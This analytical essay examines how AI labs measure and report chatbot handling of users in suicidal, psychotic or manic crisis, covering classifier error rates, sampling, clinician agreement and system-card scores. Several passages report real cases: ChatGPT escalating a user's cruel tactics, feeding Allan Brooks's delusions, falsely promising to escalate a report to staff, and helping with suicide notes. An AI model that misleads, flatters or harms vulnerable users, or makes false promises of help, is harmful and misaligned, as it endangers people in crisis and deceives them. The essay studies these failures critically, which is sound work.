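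Some people show signs of more than one problem, so the three user figures can't be added together. Only the first two categories count as a crisis. The share of users in at least one of them is between 0.15%, if everyone with signs of psychosis or mania was also suicidal, and 0.22%, if nobody was in both categories. OpenAI could have settled the question by also publishing the share of distinct users in any crisis category.

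In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Daniel, the invented user from earlier who wrote that he did not want to be alive, might well be missing from the first figure but included in the second. The two figures therefore can't be used to work out how many such messages a suicidal user typically sends. For psychosis and mania, the definitions seem to match. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, the two percentages imply that a person with signs of psychosis or mania sends about four messages that show them. OpenAI titled the suicide part "Self harm and suicide" but gave no figure for people who hurt themselves without wanting to die.

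OpenAI was fairly candid about the weaknesses of its figures. It called them its current best estimates and warned that they could change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, or as its users' behaviour changed. Because the cases are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. OpenAI also cautioned that future measurements might not be directly comparable, a caveat it could use to explain away almost any later figure. A company that expects its methods to change can publish the old and new results side by side when they do.

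OpenAI also published the estimates without error rates. It acknowledged that its system produces some false positives, but didn't say how many or whether it had corrected the percentages for them.

Other labs have published less. Anthropic's transparency hub had no figures for suicide and self-harm in the first half of 2025. Research it published that year found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support, advice or companionship. That covers everything from homesickness to divorce, and it is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's share of weekly users. Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have released any estimate of how many of their users are in crisis. OpenAI published its estimate first and drew headlines about a million suicidal people using ChatGPT, which probably discouraged other labs from publishing their own.

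### OpenAI's report on teenagers

A year later, on October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI's announcement, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, presented the figures alongside a college planner, flashcards and a teen council.

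None of these headline figures is a count of crises, helpline referrals or alerts to parents, and they are poor substitutes for one. An average of 15 minutes is consistent with a small group of teenagers talking to ChatGPT all night, and they are the ones to worry about. "Fewer than 2%" could still be worrying, because 2% is about thirteen times the share of all users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2025.

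The figure on break reminders lacks a comparison. Many conversations would end within five minutes even without a reminder. To show that the reminders work, OpenAI would need to report how often similar conversations ended when no reminder appeared. Figures on crisis interventions need the same comparison, and they can also be ambiguous. If 40% of users stop talking about suicide after a helpline banner appears, some may have called the helpline and others may have closed the app in annoyance.

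OpenAI could have published alert figures earlier, in its July post *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). There it described the notifications that parents of linked accounts can receive and extended them to a new kind of case, but didn't mention how many it had sent.

### A service with 100 million users

A count of interventions doesn't show how many people in crisis were missed or how many users were flagged by mistake. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 150,000 people, are in crisis in a given week. A classifier with 80% recall flags 120,000 of those people and misses 30,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people, it flags about 220,000 users in total, with a precision of about 55%.

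The classifier in the earlier example had the same recall as this one but ten times the rate of false flags, so its precision was only 11%. Even with this better classifier, almost half of the people flagged are not in crisis.

Notice that the service flags 0.22% of its users when only 0.15% are in crisis. If it published the first number as its prevalence, it would overstate the problem by nearly half. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

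prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.22% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), which gives 0.15%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the true rate is 0.15% rather than 0.1%, the formula gives a prevalence of about 0.09%. An error of 5 users in 10,000 therefore changes the estimate by some 60,000 people. This is why OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement should be taken literally, and why a prevalence estimate without error rates is hard to use.

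### Why the count of referrals can rise

Suppose the service sends one referral notification to each user it flags. It reports 220,000 notifications for one week and 242,000 for a week some months later, a 10% increase. Any of the following changes could have caused the increase (the numbers of false alarms and the totals are rounded).

| What changed | In crisis | Found | Missed | False alarms | Referrals |
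|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first week) | 150,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| Recall rose from 80% to 95% | 150,000 | 142,500 | 7,500 | 100,000 | 242,000 |
| More users were in crisis | 178,000 | 142,400 | 35,600 | 100,000 | 242,000 |
| The false-flag rate rose from 0.1% to 0.122% | 150,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 122,000 | 242,000 |
| The service grew to 110 million users | 165,000 | 132,000 | 33,000 | 110,000 | 242,000 |

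If recall improved, the company deserves credit for finding 22,500 more people. If a larger share of its users were in crisis, something may have gone badly wrong, possibly with the chatbot itself, and the company is missing more of them than before. If the false-flag rate rose, it is bothering 22,000 more people for no benefit. If only the user base grew, not much has changed. A reader who sees only the last column can't tell which of these happened, and in practice several would happen at once.

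OpenAI has already used a count in this way. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the cases where the institute's testers thought a crisis referral was warranted. OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period.

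That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A service can display more hotline numbers every month and still miss a quarter of the teenagers who need one. OpenAI also began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the system applies it automatically to anyone it estimates to be under 18. The number of hotline messages shown to "users under 18" may have risen that autumn just because the system identified more teenagers, even if ChatGPT treated each of them as before. OpenAI could rule this out by publishing the number of under-18 accounts each month and the share that saw a hotline message. To answer the institute's finding, it would also need to estimate how many of those teenagers should have seen one.

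The institute's result, like OpenAI's, doesn't measure recall in real conversations. Its testers wrote the prompts and decided which replies should have included a referral, and real teenagers may write quite differently.

Referral counts are also hard to interpret because they count notifications, while readers mostly want to know about users. If Anthropic let its helpline banner reappear after one hour instead of two, its count would go up even if the same users were in crisis and it detected the same ones. A company also has to decide whether a banner and a hotline number in the model's reply, shown together, count as one notification or two. SB 243 doesn't specify which, so two companies could reasonably choose differently.

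A yearly count also can't show how many people were in crisis. If the same 150,000 users of the invented service are in crisis every week, the yearly total is 150,000 people. If no user is in crisis in more than one week, it is 7.8 million. Somebody will surely multiply a weekly estimate by 52 when the first SB 243 reports come out, which gives the highest possible figure.

### The incentive to detect less

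The same service can also lower its count by raising the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the clearest cases. Suppose recall then drops to 50% and the false-flag rate to 0.02%. The classifier now flags about 95,000 users, fewer than half as many as before, and its precision rises from 55% to 79%.

The number of people in crisis whom the service misses has risen from 30,000 to 75,000. Anyone comparing the two reports would still think that the service had become safer, because fewer of its users seem to be in crisis and its flags are more often right.

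The number of child abuse reports a company files can depend heavily on how hard it looks. In 2023, Facebook sent about 17.8 million reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material, and Apple sent 267. Facebook scans for such material on a large scale, while Apple mostly did not scan its customers' stored photos. Hardly anyone believes that the gap reflects how much of the material is on each service, but a newspaper that ranked companies by number of reports would make Facebook look the worst.

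Lawsuits also give companies a reason not to flag conversations. The complaint by Adam Raine's parents relies partly on OpenAI's own records, which show that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If a company flags a conversation and does too little, the flag is evidence that it knew. A company that never flagged the conversation can say it didn't know, a defense its lawyers will have considered even though courts may not accept it.

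Labs also face pressure to detect more crises. A company that sends a helpline number at the slightest sign of distress is unlikely to be sued for it, and OpenAI treated a higher count as good news in its reply to the Youth AI Safety Institute. A high threshold can be the right choice for alerts to parents, so a service that sends fewer of them may simply be careful. There is no public evidence that any lab has weakened its detection to improve its figures. But if one did, a count alone would make it look better, and outsiders would not be able to tell why.

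### What to publish with a count

Most of this ambiguity goes away if each count comes with a suitable denominator.

| Count | Denominator or companion figure |
|---|---|
| Users flagged in a week | All users active that week, and the estimated share truly in crisis, with a margin of error |
| Referral notifications | Distinct users who received at least one |
| Conversations that staff reviewed | Conversations that the classifier sent to them |
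| Alerts to parents or trusted contacts | Accounts on which an alert was possible, and the number of alerts that proved mistaken |
| Flags that were correct | Flagged users in a random sample that clinicians checked |

The denominator for parental alerts should be the number of accounts on which alerts were working. OpenAI told Fried that much of the institute's testing of these alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered, according to Geo News, that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of them produced a timely alert. Notifications came through only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI should also publish how long activation usually takes, so that parents who link an account in the evening know that alerts may not work until morning.

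Companies should report suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania separately, along with a total that counts each user once. They should also break the counts down by age, because the interventions differ for teenagers, and by language, because a classifier may work well in English and badly in Tagalog. The DSA's figures on moderators are a precedent for reporting by language. A lab should separate its own app from apps that other companies build on its model, where it may not see the conversations or control what appears on the screen. Reporting that two teenagers in Malta triggered an alert could identify them, so companies should merge small groups or withhold numbers below a fixed, published minimum.

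Labs should also state in every report what has changed since the last one. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI extended its parental notifications to cover teenagers whose accounts it had deactivated over violent threats or acts. In August, it added notifications about eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. If OpenAI ever publishes combined alert totals for 2026, these additions alone will probably make them rise in the second half of the year. Reporting alerts about suicide and self-harm, violence, and eating disorders separately would prevent confusion about the cause, with almost no extra work.

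A new classifier is harder to allow for, because it changes the numbers within each line. The best remedy is for the lab to run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations and publish both results. For the service whose referrals rose from 220,000 to 242,000, the increase came from the new classifier if the old one still flags 220,000 people in the later week. If the old one also flags 242,000, then either the service has more users or a larger share of them show signs of crisis. National statistics offices do much the same when they change how they measure unemployment. The lab needs some extra computing time and has to keep the old classifier for a while.

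Checking a sample of the flagged users is also necessary, because only that will show whether a new classifier finds more real cases or just raises more false alarms. But it can't show whether recall has improved or more users are in crisis, because precision is 59% in both cases in the table of possible causes. Even if a company accurately published its referrals, user numbers and precision, a reader couldn't tell these two explanations apart. Running the old classifier again would separate them if the company had changed its software, but not if the users had changed instead, for example by picking up new slang for suicide that the classifier doesn't recognise. To find those people, someone has to look at the conversations that the classifier did not flag.

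## Measuring missed cases, poor replies and delays

To estimate how many people its classifier misses, a lab can have clinicians read the conversations of a random sample of unflagged users, then scale up the result. No lab seems to have published such a figure for live use. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

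### Reading the conversations nobody flagged

The invented service with 100 million weekly users had 150,000 people in crisis, and its classifier missed 30,000 of them. The company doesn't know how many it missed, but it can estimate the number by checking a random sample of its roughly 99.8 million unflagged users. A sample of 100,000 should contain about 30 missed cases. Each of these represents roughly 1,000 people, so the company would estimate that it missed 30,000 and that its recall is 120,000 ÷ 150,000, or 80%.

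Another sample of the same size might easily contain 24 cases or 37, so the company should publish a range. These 95% ranges assume that the sample contains exactly the expected number of cases.

| Unflagged users read | Missed cases found | Total missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 6,000–87,000 | 58–95% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 20,000–43,000 | 74–86% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 27,000–34,000 | 78–82% |

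The smallest sample is nearly useless, because it could give the same result for a classifier that misses 5% of people in crisis and one that misses 40%. The middle sample would be large enough to show why referrals rose from 220,000 to 242,000. A new sample of 100,000 should contain seven or eight missed cases if the classifier's recall had risen to 95%, or about 36 if more users were in crisis.

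The number of people the classifier correctly flagged, 120,000, is also an estimate, but it takes little work to make. By checking 1,000 flagged users, clinicians can place the number between about 113,000 and 127,000, a range that changes the recall figure by only about one percentage point.

If a clinician needs one minute per person, reviewing 100,000 people takes almost 1,700 hours, or about a month for ten clinicians. Some users write so much in a week that a minute won't be enough, but a company of this size can afford this review once or twice a year. The loss of privacy is harder to justify, since strangers would read the conversations of some 99,970 people who were not in crisis. A lab could limit the sample to users who let it use their chats to improve its models. But people who are afraid of being found out may be more likely to refuse, and they may also be the ones who hint at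 suicide without naming it. The measured recall would then be too high.

One overall figure can also hide a bad result for a small group. If 2% of users write in Tagalog, a sample of 100,000 contains about 2,000 of them and probably one missed case or none. To measure its recall in Tagalog, a lab has to draw a separate sample. A lab can't find people who are suicidal but never write anything that suggests it by sampling conversations.

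### Using a second, looser classifier

A lab can avoid much of this reading by running a second classifier, which needs much weaker evidence to flag someone, on the users the first did not flag. Suppose it flags 1 million of them, including 27,000 of the 30,000 missed cases. About one person in 37 in this group is a missed case, compared with one in 3,300 among all users the first did not flag, so a sample of 2,000 from the group should contain about 54.

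The clinicians still have to sample the other 98.8 million users, whom neither classifier flagged. If they read 20,000 and find no one in crisis, there could still be up to about 15,000 missed cases. Combined, the two samples give a recall of between about 71% and 86%. This estimate is almost as precise as the one from the sample of 100,000, and the clinicians read less than a quarter as much. If they find one case among the 20,000, it represents about 5,000 people and the range widens.

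Only the second sample can reveal cases that both classifiers miss, because it is drawn from users neither classifier flagged. A company will be tempted to skip it because it usually finds so little. In this example, skipping it would do little harm, as the company would report a recall of 82% instead of 80%. The harm could be greater if the same team trained both classifiers on the same data, because both may then miss the same cases, such as messages that use a new slang word for suicide.

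### When clinicians disagree

Because crises are rare, even a low error rate among the clinicians can ruin the estimate. Suppose they recognise all 30 missed cases in the sample of 100,000 but wrongly label one in every 1,000 other users as in crisis. They will report about 130 cases, and the company will conclude that its recall is 48%.

The remedy is to have more clinicians read the 130 conversations, which takes little time. This removes careless errors but not real differences of opinion about, say, a dark joke from someone who has had a bad week. Suppose all three members of a panel count 20 of the conversations as cases, at least two count 30, and at least one counts 60. If the number of correctly flagged users stays the same, recall is 86%, 80% or 67%, depending on whether a case needs three votes, two or one. In practice, the company would have to apply the same rule to the flagged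 users, which would change the number correctly flagged too. It should choose the rule before anyone sees the results and also publish recall under the other two.

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was good, not on whether the user was in crisis. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because raters often agree by chance. Two clinicians who each called half of the replies bad at random would agree on about 50% of them, rising to 68% if each called only a fifth bad. OpenAI described the agreement as "fair" but did not give the share of replies its clinicians judged to be bad.

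Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the most favourable assumption, OpenAI's figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. Raters seem to agree more when the questions are more concrete. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, used a checklist of whether a reply names the danger, shows empathy, encourages the user to reach out to others, gives a specific resource and invites the user to keep talking. When they reanalysed an earlier study in which three clinicians had used the same checklist, the average kappa was 0.73. It was highest for giving a specific resource (0.82) and lowest for naming the danger (0.64).

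Disagreement between clinicians matters most when poor replies are rare. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, pairs of clinicians would agree about 74% of the time, close to what OpenAI found. But even if a model never gave a bad reply, each clinician would still mark 15% of its replies as bad. OpenAI's clinicians were judging difficult cases, and they probably agree more often on ordinary ones. Even so, a lab that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% needs several clinicians to read each reply that one of them has marked as bad.

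### How often replies fail in live use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that recent changes had led to 65% fewer replies that didn't fully meet its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave the same figure for live conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and about 80% for conversations about emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It did not publish how often such replies occurred before or after the changes.

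A fall from 20% to 7% is a 65% reduction, and so is a fall from 2% to 0.7%. Suppose each of the 150,000 people in crisis on the invented service receives one reply that matters. Each week, 10,500 of them would still get a poor one after the first improvement, compared with 1,050 after the second. The second model's rate before the change, 2%, was already lower than the first model's rate after it, 7%. OpenAI needed to estimate the rates before and after to calculate its reductions, so it presumably had them.

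If a lab doesn't publish a failure rate for live conversations, people will use whatever number they can find. OpenAI reported that its new model met the company's standards in 91% of cases on a test of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* wrongly reports that, by the company's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The test covered more than helplines, and OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to cause bad replies. OpenAI had warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use, but it had not given the reporter a better figure to use.

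A lab that publishes an absolute rate should also report failures by severity, because a reply can fall short of "fully" meeting the standards by being a little cold or by explaining how to tie a noose. The lab also has to explain how it chose the conversations it graded. If it grades only those its classifier flagged, it leaves out the missed ones, which may well have worse replies because the model may have overlooked the same signs. Suppose 2% of replies are poor among the 120,000 people the invented service found and 20% among the 30,000 it missed. The rate for everyone in crisis is then 5.6%, almost three times the 2% the company would publish.

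### AI judges over live conversations

AI models can read millions of conversations, which clinicians can't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with reasoning models it calls AI judges. The judges searched past ChatGPT conversations in several languages for points where the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar faults. OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

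Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT suggested harsher and harsher tactics to a user who wanted to make a girl cry, while he became more anxious about whether she would answer. The judges also scored the severity of each fault from 0 to 7. More capable judges gave scores closer to those of human experts, and according to Sheahan, a model released only a year earlier had not been good enough to act as a judge. Today's models are probably better at judging than the ones used.

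OpenAI therefore has most of what it needs to publish a live failure rate for users in crisis, broken down by severity. It would have to start from a random sample of those users, because the conversations its judges picked out for a worsening mood are not typical. Clinicians would then regrade some of the replies to measure the judges' errors. If the judges mark 6% of replies as poor, catch 80% of the truly poor ones and wrongly mark 3% of the good ones, the formula that corrects prevalence gives a true rate of (6% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or about 4%. OpenAI would have to measure those errors on live conversations. It tested its judges on a set with extra examples of bad behaviour, so their precision there would not carry over to ordinary use.

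Looking for a worsening mood is a poor way to find mania and some kinds of delusion, because the user may feel wonderful. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read the transcripts and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A lab can evidently find such conversations by examining what the model writes, even when the user seems happy.

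### Replies that withdraw from the user

A model can avoid every dangerous statement and still fail the user by withdrawing from the conversation. Judd and colleagues tested this by having 43 volunteers, all therapists or trainees, play fictional clients in conversations with the open-source model OLMo-2-32b. Each conversation had seven messages, each revealing another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The volunteers put the messages into their own words and marked all 829 replies against the checklist.

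OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it gave a specific resource, such as a helpline, only 41% of the time. It invited the client to keep talking in just 14% of its replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When the seventh message was about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of what it was at the start. However, OLMo became more likely to acknowledge the risk as signs of it accumulated.

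Talking about suicide is generally safe. Judd and colleagues cite research which found that asking people about suicide in clinical settings does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A person who discloses several painful things and gets a kind reply that asks nothing may conclude that they should stop talking.

The study covers one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Claude does this. It also used only five orders of the seven risk factors, and the messages were written by therapists rather than people in crisis. But labs can easily look for the same pattern in live use. They could have AI judges apply the checklist, then publish the results by position in the conversation, such as the first, fifth and twentieth message after a user mentions suicide. A single score for "safe" replies might count OLMo's kind but closed answers as successes.

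### How long people wait for human review

Before alerting a trusted contact, OpenAI aims to review serious cases within an hour, but it hasn't published how long reviews actually take. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has very few people to read millions of ChatGPT messages, and that they are falling behind.

A lab should publish the share of cases that reviewers read within its target time and the time by which they had read 95% of cases, because an average can hide long delays. Suppose reviewers read 90% of cases within 20 minutes and the other 10%, which arrive at night, after eight hours. The lab could truthfully say that it typically reviews cases within 20 minutes. But suicidal crises are often brief, so a review after eight hours will probably come too late to help the person. With a 20-minute target, this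 lab would report 90% and eight hours.

Labs should measure delay from when the user sends the message, not from when the case reaches a reviewer. They should count unread cases as late, because a lab that averages only finished reviews will seem faster the more cases it abandons. They should also report nights and weekends separately from office hours, and English separately from other languages, because a small team is unlikely to have a Korean speaker available at all times.

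Some users wait for a review that isn't coming. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had triggered a flag. Adler describes these as false promises. A suicidal person who gets such a reply might stop looking for other help. Sheahan found that OpenAI's judges can already catch ChatGPT promising background work it can't do, so they could presumably count false promises of human help too.

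### Whether interventions help

PolitiFact reports that, according to a court filing by OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times before he died. His family's lawyer responds that it also gave him instructions and offered to write a suicide note. One death can't show that referrals are useless, but advice that someone has received a hundred times clearly isn't working for them, and a yearly count of referrals would include it as a hundred interventions. A lab could publish the number of users who received more than, say, ten referrals in a month. It could also change what the service does for those users, perhaps by offering a safety plan or human review.

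The closest precedent for measuring such interventions is discouraging. In 2017, Facebook began using software to scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts, including worried comments from friends. Trained reviewers checked what it found and could send the person helpline details or ask local emergency services to make a wellness check. Because of privacy law, Facebook did not run the system in the European Union. It reported more than 100 wellness checks in one month of 2017 and, by late 2018, about 3,500 in a year. It also said that its most urgent cases reached the authorities twice as quickly as others, but it did not give either time.

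Ian Barnett and John Torous objected in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that Facebook had not published the programme's outcomes, and that it was doing something close to medical research without the usual consent and ethical oversight. The first objection is hard to answer, because the figure of 3,500 doesn't show how many people were in danger when help arrived, how many were fine, or how many had a frightening encounter with the police. Emergency services don't report back on individuals, but a company that requests thousands of visits could have asked a few police forces or ambulance services for totals.

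Chatbot companies can do better because they can record some outcomes themselves, such as how many people saw a helpline banner and how many tapped it. If the banner has a dedicated link or phone number, the helpline can count how many of those people reached a counsellor and give the company the total without names. Suppose 100,000 people see the banner, 4,000 tap it and 1,500 reach a counsellor. The company then knows that more than half of those who tapped it gave up or couldn't get through, perhaps because of a long queue. The total will leave out people who dial from memory or use another phone, and it can't show whether the call helped.

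To find out what works, a lab has to randomly assign similar users to different designs and compare the results. Withholding a helpline from suicidal people would be wrong, but the lab can compare two reasonable versions of a banner, or a banner that returns after one hour with one that returns after two. To detect a rise from 4% to 5% in the share of people who tap the banner, the lab needs about 6,700 users in each group. The invented service flags that many people in less than a day. Users should know that the lab runs such trials, and an independent ethics board should approve them.

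Clinicians' uncertainty makes these trials more useful. In *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, Giacomazzo reports that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged in 2026 that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. Laura Reiley, the journalist and mother in the title, rejected this response. Reiley's daughter, who died in 2025, had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, which also helped edit her suicide note. If experts are unsure, OpenAI has good reason to publish what it learns, because it has more conversations to learn from than any of them.

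However, nobody should expect a lab to publish the number of lives it has saved. If about 0.1% of flagged users die by suicide within a year, a trial would need around 1.5 million users in each group to reliably detect a 10% fall in deaths. The lab would also have to match its users to death records. Helpline contacts and users' accounts of how they felt the next day are weaker evidence but much easier to get.

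### The harm from false alarms

In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that hotline messages kept interrupting conversations about the user's own past. The user said the messages caused anger and more distress, and asked for a way to turn them off and a way to report mistakes. This is one person's account, and we don't know how common the experience is. But the invented service shows a banner to about 100,000 people a week who are not in crisis, and if it upsets 2% of them, that is 2,000 people a week.

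A button for reporting mistakes would help, though mostly annoyed people would press it. A better method is to survey a random sample of people a day after they see the banner, asking whether it was useful, irrelevant or upsetting. The sample should include people who were in crisis, since a banner shown to the right person can still make them feel dismissed.

Mistaken alerts to other people need closer attention because the user can't dismiss them. After alerting a teenager's parent, a lab could ask each of them separately what happened, and publish how many said the alert led to a helpful conversation, a fight, a punishment or nothing. Some teenagers won't answer honestly if a parent can see the screen, so the teenager's questions should go only to their own account and include a way to reach help.

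## Reporting tests run before release

Before releasing a model, a lab has no live conversations to measure, so it relies on tests. It reports the results in a *model card* or *system card*, a document that accompanies the model and describes its intended use, tests and limits.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when most models did one narrow job. Each card would state in a page or two what the model was for, what it shouldn't be used for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, split the errors by age and gender and showed that the model often labeled older men as smiling when they weren't. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that. A similar card on how a model handles users in crisis would give separate results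 for teenagers, Spanish speakers and people who are manic.

A chatbot does many jobs, and people use it inside a product that has its own instructions, classifiers and banners. Labs therefore moved to longer documents called system cards, such as the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Much of a system card still describes the model alone. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests on difficult prompts without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so the scores don't describe what a ChatGPT user would get. They may be closer to what someone would get from another company's app built on the same model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no safeguards beyond those built into the model.

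Cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, another card with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Even a current card can be wrong. The Astra card's change log records that OpenAI corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after release because it had run the test with the wrong settings. And because a lab writes the card before release, the card can't include harm the model causes afterward.

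### OpenAI's scores from October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested it on more than 1,000 conversations in each of three areas. It chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies and used another AI model to grade the answers. Clinicians separately compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on smaller sets. OpenAI reported these results:

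| Area | Passed, August model | Passed, October model | Clinicians' finding: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) |
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) |

The clinicians seem to have found a smaller improvement than the automated grader measured. The failure rate the grader measured for psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians' comparison used a different baseline, but we can connect the two using OpenAI's August 2025 statement that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If that figure is comparable, clinicians would have found at most about 19% fewer bad replies from the October model than from the August one. The three figures come from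 different sets of conversations, so this is only a rough check.

One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A model that has learned a guide will do well with a grader that applies it, even if clinicians disagree with the guide. The pass mark is also fairly low. A cold or useless reply can pass because the grader, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, checks whether the model wrote anything OpenAI's policies forbid.

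Scores for the same models also changed from one card to the next. In the addendum, OpenAI reported scores for handling self-harm intent of 87.4% for the August model and 93.3% for the October model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, which followed soon afterwards, both models scored 89.3% and the new GPT-5.1 Instant scored 90.9%. A reader comparing that 90.9% with the October model's 93.3% in the addendum would conclude that ChatGPT had got worse, but the table in the second card shows a slight gain.

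That table does show GPT-5.1 Instant doing worse than the October model on mental health (88.3% against 94.4%) and emotional reliance (94.5% against 98.6%). It also casts some doubt on moving sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. GPT-5's reasoning version scored higher than the October model on self-harm intent (95.9% against 89.3%) but only about half as high on mental health (46.6% against 94.4%). At that time, the switch might have helped a suicidal user but harmed a manic one. A lab that uses such a switch should publish the receiving model's scores separately for each kind of crisis.

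ABC7 News mistook the 9% failure rate on OpenAI's test for a failure rate in real use. A reader who applied it to the station's other figure, 1.2 million people a week, would conclude that ChatGPT fails about 108,000 suicidal people every week, which nobody has measured. OpenAI had warned against such readings several paragraphs above the score. A label on the number itself, such as "91% on conversations we chose for their difficulty", would have been harder to miss.

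### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published tests of longer exchanges. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations it had built from real situations. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%.

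These two results can't come from the same test and measure. A model that already replies safely 95% of the time can improve by only about 5%, and a 50% rise requires a starting rate of 67% or less. The May test may have been harder, the model may have got worse in between, or OpenAI may have meant that unsafe replies fell by half.

The May update also introduced the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat to another. With them, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI rated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because if a summary wrongly records that Daniel has attempted suicide before, ChatGPT may misread whatever he writes next. The average also doesn't show whether many summaries contain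 small mistakes or a few contain serious ones.

Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models in three ways in late 2025, all without the system prompt that Claude.ai users get. It reported the share of responses on suicide and self-harm that were appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
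| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 86% | 78% | Not given |
| Continuing a conversation with an older Claude model | 36% | 91% | 73% | Not given |

The models all score near the maximum on the single-message test, so it hardly separates them. Anthropic also tested harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of them. The multi-turn test is more demanding and covers whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much.

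For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations with an older model, which users had sent in through the feedback button, and had the new model continue them midway. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder. This is a good test of recovery, but it can't measure how often conversations go wrong in the first place. Anthropic describes it as the harder test, yet Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than on the multi-turn one.

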